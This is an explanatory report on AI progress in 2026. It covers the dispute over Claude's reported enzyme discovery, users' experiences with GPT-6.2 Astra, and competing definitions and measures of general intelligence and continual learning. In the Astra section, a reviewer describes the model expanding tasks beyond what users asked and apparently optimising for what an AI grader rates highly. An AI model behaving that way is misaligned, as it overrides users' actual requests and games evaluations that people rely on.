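In September 2026, Anthropic announced an apparent discovery in biology, where the goal is much vaguer. Its scientists had asked agents to search genetic databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Biologists use these enzymes as tools, and an unusual one might become a new tool.

According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and selected 20 for closer study. One agent noticed that in the DNA of jumbo phages, large viruses that infect bacteria, the gene for the enzyme was next to a gene for an unknown protein and a long row of repeated DNA segments. This strange arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.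 Anthropic called the new enzymes ARTs. Their function is still unknown, and other scientists had not reviewed the results when the company published them.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) claims that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". If so, it is impressive that Claude noticed the system, because ordinary search software sorts genes by features that somebody has listed beforehand and misses anything strange that isn't on the list.

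A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same systems, which they called "jumbotrons", for four years. They hadn't published their findings, but they had used Claude throughout much of the work and had given it a draft of his dissertation, a manuscript about the enzymes and other unpublished details. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a republished New York Times article, says that Mestre's messages and files seem to show that Claude was extensively involved in his research. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that he and many others in the field already knew about the systems.

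Mestre worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models. The company says that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists have no access to them, and that it knows of no earlier publication describing the system.

So the discovery was not new to science, at least if Mestre is right that the systems are the same. That doesn't settle whether it was new to Claude. There are several ways in which Claude could have arrived at it:

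- It could have noticed the repeats by itself, as Anthropic says.
- It could have learned about them from Mestre's conversations, which would mean that Anthropic's denial is wrong.
- It could have learned something from another document. A biotechnology company filed a patent in 2023 that covers the enzymes Mestre found, and patent applications normally become public after about 18 months. Whether this one mentioned the repeats is unclear.
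- Anthropic's scientists could have steered it. They gave the agents five example enzymes but have not described their exact prompts.

Mestre finds the resemblance suspicious because the enzymes are rare and their repeats are hard to tell apart from random DNA. The agents also retrieved data from a 2022 experiment on infected bacteria and used it to show that the virus makes a lot of RNA from the repeats. His group had analysed the same data a year earlier and told Claude about it. But he accepts that it could be a coincidence, since people in the field do similar things. Anyone checking whether the repeats were active would look for that kind of experiment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable system, which makes it more plausible that Claude found the system on its own.

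Anthropic does have supporting evidence. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the session records show Claude looking directly at the DNA and recognising the repeats as unusual. They also found signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This counts against the simplest kind of recall, in which the model just names an enzyme it has read about, but counts less against a subtler kind. A model that had absorbed Mestre's manuscript might look at the same DNA, react to the same repeats and be more inclined to think them important, and the record would not show that the manuscript was the reason.

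Anthropic could test this by repeating the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre shared his findings, although an older model might fail simply because it is weaker. It could also plant an invented anomaly of a different kind in the database and see whether the agents flag it. If they did, that would show that Claude can notice oddities nobody has described, whatever happened in this case. Until someone runs such a test, the enzyme is poor evidence either way. Anthropic's denial is specific, and nobody has produced evidence against it, but outsiders cannot check it.

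The dispute over fluid equations raised the same problem, which will come up more often as more scientists use these systems. Mestre has begun moving his projects away from Claude.

### What users notice

Most people who use AI at work want it to do what they meant and don't need it to make a discovery. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, describes a "jagged frontier" in what models can do, meaning that they are surprisingly good at some hard tasks and surprisingly bad at some easy ones. In April 2025, he suggested that the best models of the day might count as a "Jagged AGI", superhuman in many areas but unreliable enough that people need expertise to know where to trust them (quoted in Willison, 2025).

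The weak spots of AI models shift. In *Ethan Mollick*, a 2026 Sana Labs interview, the host pointed out that models were winning gold in mathematics Olympiads before ChatGPT could reliably count the Rs in "strawberry". Mollick replied that the frontier changes over time. In June he called Claude Fable "another big jump".

Mollick (2025), in *The Shape of AI*, argues that a very capable system can't automate a job if it fails at one essential part of it. Suppose a research project takes a person 100 hours, 90 of them on engineering. An agent that did all the engineering instantly would make the project ten times faster, but someone would still have to spend ten hours deciding what to test and what the results meant. Kirgis and colleagues' findings look similar, in that their agents produced bad papers alone but might be very useful to a researcher who supplied the judgement.

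GPT-6.2 Astra seems to be an extreme case. It scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but in a review from late November, thezvi says that it solves extremely hard problems yet has extreme difficulty working out what the user wants. He describes it as having very high intelligence and "very low wisdom". He says it often expands a task beyond what he asked for, and he thinks it is good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. That could be because OpenAI's training rewarded high ratings from such a grader, but this is a guess.

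Every, a company of about 30 people that tries new models on its own coding, writing and design work, was also disappointed. Those who tried the model there found it worse at writing and too quick to stop when building software, and none of them switched back to it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that OpenAI had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with".

Other users disagreed. Several people working on mathematics or other technical problems were delighted, and one said Astra had finished a project he had spent two months on with Claude Opus 5.5. Another thought it had worse judgement than Claude but wrote more clearly, whereas Every had complained about its writing.

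These are individual judgements, mostly from enthusiasts who chose to post them, and they don't show how often the model misreads a request. Their advantage over a benchmark is that the people making them had real work to do and knew what they wanted, so they could notice when a technically excellent answer was useless. But they couldn't know whether a problem was new to the model. The mathematician with the two-month project may have needed an original idea, or a lemma from a paper that Astra had seen in training. He may also have been nearly finished when he switched.

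A better study would choose tasks from real jobs in advance and assign them at random to people working with or without an agent. The person who requested the work would then judge the results without knowing who or what produced them. This would measure agents' usefulness much better than a collection of posts could. To test transfer as well, the study would need tasks that depend on unpublished information, as the shadow evaluations did.

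Benchmarks of office work can give a different impression than users do. Astra came first on one benchmark, GDPx, and the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that it scored 37.6% on the alignment part, four times the previous best. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, in which Astra asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. The two impressions could both be right, because a model can learn to ask permission when a mistake would obviously be serious and still misjudge what somebody wants from an essay.

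Some users get around this problem by giving their instructions to Claude, which passes the hard technical parts to Astra and checks that Astra stays on the task. If this works as well as they say, some models of late 2026 can understand a request, and Astra's trouble with it has more to do with how OpenAI trained that model than with any general limit.

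## Definitions of general intelligence, and scores on human ability tests

A model that plays unfamiliar games perfectly but misreads what a user wants is generally intelligent by some definitions and not by others. People who announce that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived often don't define it. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

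*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, a physicist, who used it for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can do almost any work that needs human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently coined the term in 2001 for a book about machines that can learn to solve problems nobody prepared them for. By spring 2026, Gubrud was saying that AGI was already here, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Legg and his colleagues at Google DeepMind were still working out how to measure progress toward it.

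### Earning rewards, learning quickly and doing jobs

In 2007, Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They expressed this as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent, represented by its rule for choosing actions. Each μ is an environment, a program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. V(μ, π) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight, as in Solomonoff induction. The sum includes every environment that a computer could simulate.

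Suppose there were only three environments, whose shortest programs were 2, 4 and 10 bits long. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/16 and 1/1,024. A generalist that collects 0.6 of the reward in each of the first two environments and 0.1 in the third would score 0.188. A specialist that collects 0.2 in each of the first two and all of the reward in the third would score 0.063, because its perfect result in the third environment adds less than 0.001.

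One agent can have a higher Υ than another, but no value of Υ stands for human-level intelligence. As with Solomonoff induction, nobody can calculate Υ exactly, and the ranking of two agents can depend on the choice of programming language. Simulating a conversation with a person would take an enormous program, so that conversation alone would have almost no weight in the score.

François Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* objected to measuring skill alone, because a developer can buy skill with more training data or more built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form, a system's score is the average over many tasks of

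difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

If two systems reach the same level at a new game, one after 20 practice games and the other after 20 million, the quick learner is far more intelligent by Chollet's measure. By Legg and Hutter's formula, the quick learner's only advantage is the reward it collects while the other is still learning. The ARC tests try to put Chollet's idea into practice. He has also suggested an informal sign that AGI has arrived: people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

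Google DeepMind's "levels of AGI", which Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, rate how well a system performs compared with people separately from how wide a range of tasks it can do. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person. A "Competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult, an "Expert" the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system beats everyone. A chess engine can therefore be superhuman but narrow. A Competent AGI has to reach the median on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues rated the ChatGPT of 2023 one level lower, as Emerging AGI.

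Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google also treats generality and level as separate, but he thinks generality is enough for AGI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, a 2023 Noema essay, he and Peter Norvig compared the language models of the time to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but people could program it to do almost anything. On this view, AGI arrived when models started to handle language, and later models are improved versions of it.

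OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A test score couldn't establish that a system meets this standard, which would show in its effects on jobs and wages. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly also considered a threshold of $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. Conversely, a system could match people at every mental task and still not meet the charter's definition because it costs too much or because the law requires a human signature.

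### A profile of human abilities

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without using psychologists' research on it. Hendrycks and his 32 co-authors tried to correct this. They define AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's, and they test for this with tasks adapted from human ability tests.

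Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most modern intelligence tests follow. Psychologists have given large numbers of people many different tests and used a statistical method called factor analysis to find which scores rise and fall together. For example, people with large vocabularies tend to know more facts, so a single broad ability probably contributes to both.

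*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the theory as having three layers, with more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom, 16 broad ones above them, and a general factor called g at the top. The general factor reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on the others. One broad ability is fluid reasoning, or solving new problems without relying on stored knowledge. Others involve smell, touch and movement.

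Hendrycks and colleagues left out the physical abilities and settled on ten domains, each worth 10% of the total.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
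| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage because it could not reliably retain anything it learned in one session for the next. The sample questions include "What was the main conflict in the movie I showed to you last weekend?" and a request to follow a format agreed earlier in the week. GPT-5 also lost marks for memory retrieval because it often made things up. One question is about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, and the correct response is that no such campaign took place.

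Developers can hide some of these weaknesses by putting a whole project's documents into the prompt, or by letting the model search the web for a fact it can't recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that a long prompt is expensive, overloads the model's attention and cannot hold weeks of accumulated experience.

The grading involves a lot of judgement because there is no fixed set of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, and anyone can decide whether a model can do them. They acknowledge that a score of 100% represents someone highly proficient in every domain, which is more than a college degree requires. One sample question asks for the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, which plenty of well-educated adults would have to look up.

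Nobody seems to have published scores for the models of 2026. The website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, relied on the 2025 scores. The three points GPT-5 lost in reasoning were for inducing rules and for adapting to feedback, as in a card-sorting game where the player has to work out the rule from hearing only "right" or "wrong". The ARC results suggest that the best models have become much better at both, but recovering all three points would raise the total only from 57% to 60%. The mathematics score was already at its maximum in 2025, so further progress there, even helping to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, would not raise the total.

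### How much one zero should count

The total score is the arithmetic mean of the ten domain scores, so a system with perfect scores in nine domains and zero in the other would get 90%, even if the zero meant it could not remember anything since yesterday. Hendrycks and colleagues give a nearly identical example and recommend reporting all ten domain scores along with the total.

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. The table shows how GPT-5's overall score would change if only its memory storage score changed.

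| Long-term memory storage | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| 1% | 57.1% | 38.6% |
| 10% | 58.0% | 48.5% |
| 30% | 60.0% | 54.2% |
| 100% | 67.0% | 61.1% |

When the memory score rises from zero to slightly above zero, the arithmetic mean barely changes, while the geometric mean jumps by almost 39 points. The two results seem equally hard to defend.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looked for a compromise. Both means belong to a family with the formula

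M(p) = ( (s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n )^(1/p)

where s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores. The lower p is, the less a strength can make up for a weakness. For a system with two domains at 90% and 10%, p = 1 gives the arithmetic mean of 50%. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, which is 30%, and p = −1 gives the harmonic mean, which is 18%. Fourati averaged M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1 and called the result a measure of coherence. GPT-5 scored 24% and GPT-4 scored 7%.

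The formula is undefined for a score of zero when p is negative, so Fourati replaced zeros with one in a million. This strongly affects some of his figures. He reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, but the true value is zero, and replacing zeros with one in a trillion would have given about 4%. The coherence score is affected much less and would still be about 22% with a true zero.

The bigger problem is that the 24% mostly reflects one weakness. On the same measure, a system with perfect scores in nine domains and zero in the tenth would score below 40%. Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30% on memory storage. Its coherence score would be about 54%, more than double GPT-5's, while its arithmetic mean would be three points higher.

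Fourati justifies such a severe penalty by arguing that mental abilities depend on one another, so a serious failure in one limits the rest. That is often true of people, but Henry Molaison, the best-known case of a person with almost no memory storage, is evidence against it. After brain surgery in 1953, he could no longer form long-term memories of facts and events. He needed care for the rest of his life, yet he scored above average on an intelligence test two years after the surgery. Few people would say that he had lost his general intelligence, although he could not have held a job running a project. Whether a zero for memory storage should remove 10% of the score or most of it depends on whether a definition of AGI is supposed to capture the intelligence he kept or his inability to live and work independently.

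Fourati also noted that the coherence score was close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak support, since the two scales are unrelated. Models scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026, but their coherence scores could not have risen that high unless their long-term memory had improved just as much.

### Google DeepMind's framework

Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, published their own list of ten faculties in March 2026. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

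They propose to test a system on private tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks under the same conditions to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms. The result is a profile of ten percentiles with no overall score, which avoids the problem of averaging. It also compares systems with people who took the same test, which Hendrycks and colleagues' scores do not.

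Burnell and colleagues have only a plan so far. The profiles they show are of imaginary systems, and they say that good tests are scarce for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. According to @IT's *AGIはどうすれば実現するのか？* (2026), DeepMind ran a public contest in March and April for new tests of those four abilities and of executive functions.

Burnell and colleagues write that a system below the human median in even one faculty is likely to struggle with some real tasks, while one above the median in all ten should do well in many. Most people are not above the median in all ten, so they would fail a definition of AGI that requires matching the typical person at everything. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. The faculties are correlated, so the true share is higher, but surely still a minority.

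The framework also treats tools differently. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because outsiders often can't separate the model from the software around it. An assistant that saves notes between conversations could then earn credit for memory, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call the notes a workaround. Burnell and colleagues recognise that if a system can search the internet during a history test, the test measures searching and not memory. They require at least that the people in the comparison get the same tools.

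### What a human test measures in a machine

Ability tests work partly because people who are good at one task are often good at related ones. Someone who can repeat a long string of digits backwards will probably also be good at reasoning, because the same limited working memory helps with both. A language model can look back at any digit in its prompt, so repeating digits is easy for it and doesn't tell us much about its reasoning. In the scores above, GPT-4 got full marks for working memory with text and zero for on-the-spot reasoning, a combination that would be very strange in a person. GPT-5's speed results are also odd. It reads, writes and does simple sums quickly, but it got only 3 points out of 10 for speed because it was slow at tasks with images, sound and a mouse pointer.

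In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure, and measurement invariance if the same score means the same thing in different groups. An English vocabulary test, for example, may measure verbal ability well among native speakers but poorly among people who arrived in the country last year. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that decades of use with people show only that different testers can follow the same procedure, and don't establish either property for machines.

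Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies which found that the abilities of AI systems also rise together, so models may have something like a general factor. But those abilities were highly correlated with the amount of computation used in training. Larger models, which take more computation to train, tend to be better at all of them, and this could produce the same pattern even if the abilities had nothing else in common.

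This problem is less serious if one treats the ten domains as a checklist of things people can do. A model that can't remember yesterday's conversation lacks that ability, regardless of the statistics of human memory. High scores are harder to interpret, because a model that passes a sample of memory or reasoning tasks may fail others that a person with the same score would find easy.

### The dispute in *Nature*

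In February 2026, *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argued that language models already have human-level general intelligence. They started from a common informal definition, that a generally intelligent system can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that they looked for breadth across many fields and depth within them. They did not require perfection, mastery of every task or a human way of thinking, because no person is perfect or can do everything, and an alien could be intelligent without thinking like us.

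Chen and colleagues described three tiers of evidence for general intelligence. The lowest is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. In a Turing test published in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real people. The middle tier is expert performance, such as winning gold medals in olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several subjects. The highest is revolutionary discovery. Chen and colleagues thought that models had reached the first two tiers, and that few people reach the third. In their view, we judge other people's intelligence from what they say and do, usually on much weaker evidence than we have for models, and should judge machines in the same way.

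In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of a reply published in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued that Chen and colleagues had changed the definition of general intelligence from flexible competence that carries over to new situations, as researchers had used the term, to good results on benchmarks. Developers can train a system for a benchmark, and it may then do badly when conditions change only slightly. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argued that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, for example, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen, but nobody concludes from this that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people.

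Much of this disagreement is about definitions, and no experiment can settle whether the definition of intelligence should include learning speed. Chen and colleagues dismissed the objection that models need far more data than children, arguing that a chess master who took ten years to learn plays just as well as one who took a year. Chollet defines intelligence by the speed of learning, so by his definition the slower learner is less intelligent. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes the AI researcher Joscha Bach, who similarly says that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than we have and would learn much better.

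Chen and colleagues also argue that general intelligence doesn't require independence or physical ability. They compared a model to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be wise without ever speaking first, and cited Stephen Hawking to show that intelligence doesn't need movement. Not all readers of *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, were convinced. Daniel Story noted that their comment defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then calls it biased to expect some of those abilities. Will Conner objected that general intelligence plausibly requires a system to form new goals in new situations, and that the comment gave hardly any argument against this. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) also criticizes Chen and colleagues for switching from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same.

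Memory is also a problem for Chen and colleagues' definition. Nearly every human can remember what someone said yesterday, and GPT-5 scored zero on this cognitive task a few months before the comment appeared. They could reply that "almost all" allows a few gaps, as it would for Henry Molaison, but then whether a model qualifies depends on how large a gap "almost" allows, and they concede that any exact threshold is arbitrary.

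The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a deeper objection on Daily Nous. In principle, somebody could store a good reply to every possible conversation in a giant table. A machine that looked up its replies there would pass any typed test without being intelligent, so intelligence can't be just a matter of behaviour. Maudlin is right about that, and he considers the table's size irrelevant because his point is about the concept of intelligence. But the size matters a lot when we judge a real model. A table with an entry for every 100-character message made of letters and spaces would need about 10¹⁴³ entries, far more than there are atoms in the visible universe. A real model has nowhere near enough room to store its answers this way, so it has to produce most of them by some more general method.

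The part of the dispute that concerns transfer is how general that method is, and this can be tested. Quattrociocchi and colleagues offered some direct evidence. When people and language models rated the reliability of news sources, their final ratings often matched, but people became less confident when the evidence was thin or conflicting, while the models stayed confident. If models and people use different processes, their behaviour should differ somewhere in this way, and a well-chosen test can find the difference.

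Their economic evidence is weaker. They cited an estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and reports that only a minority of firms see a meaningful return from it. But firms can be slow to use a perfectly intelligent system. The studies they cited on how much of people's jobs AI can do also date from 2023, before reasoning models existed.

The evidence on transfer favoured Quattrociocchi and colleagues in February. A month later, the best model scored 0.50% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, a poor result for a system with human-level general intelligence. By the end of the year, the same kind of evidence favoured Chen and colleagues much more, because models could learn those games and contribute new ideas to mathematics. Agents' failures on open research questions still support the sceptics in fields where results can't be checked quickly. But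 Quattrociocchi and colleagues had already discounted solutions to open mathematical problems, arguing that statistical approximation is not intelligence however good it becomes. New evidence about transfer could not change that conclusion unless they named a result that approximation alone could not produce.

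## Abilities that researchers say are missing

In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories. Several prominent researchers think a system can't be generally intelligent until it can keep learning on the job. Some of them also think that language models need too many examples to learn, make mistakes too unpredictably, don't understand the physical world, or can't set goals or form new concepts. They disagree about whether solving these problems will take a new kind of AI or just more of what developers already do.

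### Learning after release

Continual learning means keeping knowledge and skills gained after training without losing earlier ones. Developers normally freeze a model's weights when they release it, so later conversations don't change them.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who shared the 2024 Turing Award, considers it a fundamental flaw that language models don't learn from experience. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that a language model is never really surprised, because an unexpected event doesn't change it. Patel replied that a model working on a mathematics problem often notices a mistake and tries something else. Sutton didn't count this as learning from the world, and in 2026 he was still objecting that the model's weights never change.

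Sutton doesn't think more training before release can solve the problem. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his former student and co-founder at Oak Lab, argue that the world is far more complex than any one system in it, if only because it contains others that are just as complex. A system can therefore only approximate the world, and has to keep adjusting to the part it encounters. Their interviewer pointed out that some self-driving companies train mainly in simulation. Javed answered that engineers had to keep fixing those simulators by hand when they didn't match real roads.

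One reason companies don't simply keep training a released model is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new damages old knowledge. Suppose a tiny model predicts delivery times in days. It adds the weights w₁ and w₂ for customer A, and w₂ and w₃ for customer B. All three weights are 1, so it correctly predicts two days for each customer. Then A moves house, and A's deliveries now take four days. Ordinary training raises w₁ and w₂ equally, to 2. This corrects the prediction for A but raises the prediction for B to three days, although B's deliveries still take two.

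Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable". His first remedy is to give each weight its own step size, which the system also learns. If the system had learned to barely change w₂ because several customers' predictions depend on it, w₁ would rise to 3 and B's prediction would stay at two days. His second remedy is continual backprop, which he and other colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. Ordinary networks start with varied random weights but gradually lose that variety, so this method keeps adding new random units to try out during training. Javed says developers would have to train a large model from scratch this way, and nobody has yet shown that it works at that scale.

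Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that models learn essentially nothing after release, and that engineers do the learning for them by gathering data and building replacements. They propose a high-level roadmap for a system with one part that learns by watching, another that learns by acting, and a third that switches between them. A toddler switches in a similar way when she plays with a new toy and then stops to watch another child use it.

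### Six months in a new job

Suppose an insurance company hires a claims handler and sets up an AI model to do the same work. The model's weights never change, but it keeps notes. At 40 claims a day, each has handled about 5,000 claims after six months.

Notes work well for facts and procedures. If one hospital always puts the date of treatment in the wrong box, the model can write that down and get it right from then on. The company can also give the notes to a thousand copies of the model at once, which it can't do with an employee's memory.

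The company might instead try to keep every claim in the prompt. In his October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel compared how much information a model stores per token in its weights and in its working memory. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, learned from 15 trillion tokens, so its weights hold about 0.07 bits for each token of training text. While it reads a prompt, it uses about 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token, some 35 million times as much. Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, compared what a model learned in training to a hazy recollection of something it read a year ago.

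A prompt is an excellent place to keep information, but it uses a lot of working memory. If each claim takes 2,000 tokens, 5,000 claims come to ten million tokens, or 3.2 terabytes at Llama 3's memory use per token. Newer designs need less, but keeping summaries and looking up old cases when they seem relevant will usually take less memory still. The model then has only what it wrote down and what its search finds.

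A lot of skill is also hard to write down. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and can no longer walk. Some learn to walk again by watching their feet, but this takes two or three years, even though they could have read the instruction "watch your feet" on the first day. A claims handler may start to sense that a claim is suspicious before she can explain why. The model can imitate some of this by comparing a claim with past cases, but its notes won't make it better at reading a blurred scan.

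Patel (2025) reached a similar view after spending more than a hundred hours building small AI tools for his podcast. He concluded that it is hard to get humanlike work out of language models, and that companies aren't holding back on using them just because their managers are old-fashioned.

Updating the weights could carry more of this skill. Javed names two commercial examples from Cursor, a maker of programming software. As he understands it, the company collects data from many users and uses it to update a shared model. The large batch limits forgetting, but one customer can't teach the model something specific this way. Karpathy suggests that each person could have a small set of extra weights instead. One such method, called LoRA, leaves a large table of weights W alone and adds the product of two thin tables:

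W′ = W + BA

If the matrix W has 8,192 rows and columns, it contains about 67 million weights. If matrix B has 16 columns and matrix A has 16 rows, together they contain about 262,000 weights, or 0.4% as many. A company could store a separate B and A for each customer. Karpathy compares the missing step to sleep, when a person's brain seems to turn some of the day's events into lasting knowledge.

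In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues trained a model to write its own study material about a passage and then update its weights on that material. When later tested without the passage in view, the model answered 47.0% of the questions about it correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as it trained on one passage after another, its performance on the earlier ones declined.

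Notes help models learn more than critics implied in 2025. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games almost perfectly when it could keep its earlier reasoning, with no change to its weights. But a game lasts hours at most and its rules stay the same, so this result doesn't show whether notes are enough for a job. A company using the model could test this by comparing its accuracy in the first and sixth months, then erasing the notes and measuring how much of the gain disappears.

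### Learning from fewer examples

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the central problem is that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever — We're moving from the age of scaling*, Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are like the first but even more extreme.

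Part of the explanation may be that reinforcement learning gets little information from each attempt. Karpathy describes a model that tries a problem 100 times and gets the right answer three times. Training then encourages every step in the three successful attempts, including wrong turns that happened not to matter. The average information in a right-or-wrong grade at that success rate is

−0.03 log₂ 0.03 − 0.97 log₂ 0.97 ≈ 0.19 bits

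If each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, the model gets about a fifth of a bit of information about which of those tokens were good choices. A person would review the solution and work out which parts had helped.

A value function, which estimates during a task how well things are going, could make learning more efficient. For example, a chess player who loses a piece for nothing can tell before the game ends that the last move was bad. Sutskever suspects that emotions do something similar for people. He describes a man who lost his emotions after brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks. However, Sutskever thinks a value function would only speed up learning that is possible without one. He says he has ideas about the deeper principle but won't discuss them publicly.

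One reply is that people don't start from nothing. A teenager may learn to drive in ten hours, but evolution had already supplied most of her vision and coordination. Karpathy calls a model's initial training a "crappy evolution" that plays the same role. If so, a fair comparison that counts the trillions of tokens in that training must also count the millions of years of evolution behind human abilities.

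Sutskever accepts that evolution prepared us for vision and movement, but argues that mathematics and programming are too recent for that. Patel adds that DNA can't specify every connection in a brain. The human genome has about three billion letters of four kinds, so it holds at most about 750 megabytes, while a brain has many trillions of connections. Evolution probably passed on a good way of learning more than it passed on knowledge.

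The gap now looks much smaller for tasks that a model learns in its prompt. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind system that could play 57 Atari games but not a 58th. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was learning the hidden ARC games in fewer actions than people typically needed. It had far more training than any person, so this shows that a model can become a quick learner after extensive training, but Sutskever's complaint about the training itself still applies.

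### A model of the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta to found AMI Labs, which is trying to build what he calls world models. In an April 2026 talk reported by Brown University (2026), he described a world model as one that predicts what the world will be like after an action. The system can then use it to plan:

ŝₜ₊₁ = M(sₜ, aₜ)

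The model M takes the current state of the world, sₜ, and a possible action, aₜ, and predicts the result, ŝₜ₊₁. For example, a robot that has to move a cup can predict the results of pushing it 5 centimetres and 20 centimetres. If the longer push would send the cup off the table, the robot chooses the shorter one without having to try both. For a longer task, it feeds each prediction back into M and compares whole sequences of actions.

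Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* reports that in September 2026 LeCun presented his own design, JEPA, as a more promising approach than language models. JEPA predicts an abstract description of what comes next instead of the exact words or pixels. In a video of a car passing a tree, the car's path is fairly predictable but the movement of each leaf isn't, so a good description would include the car's path and omit the leaves' movement.

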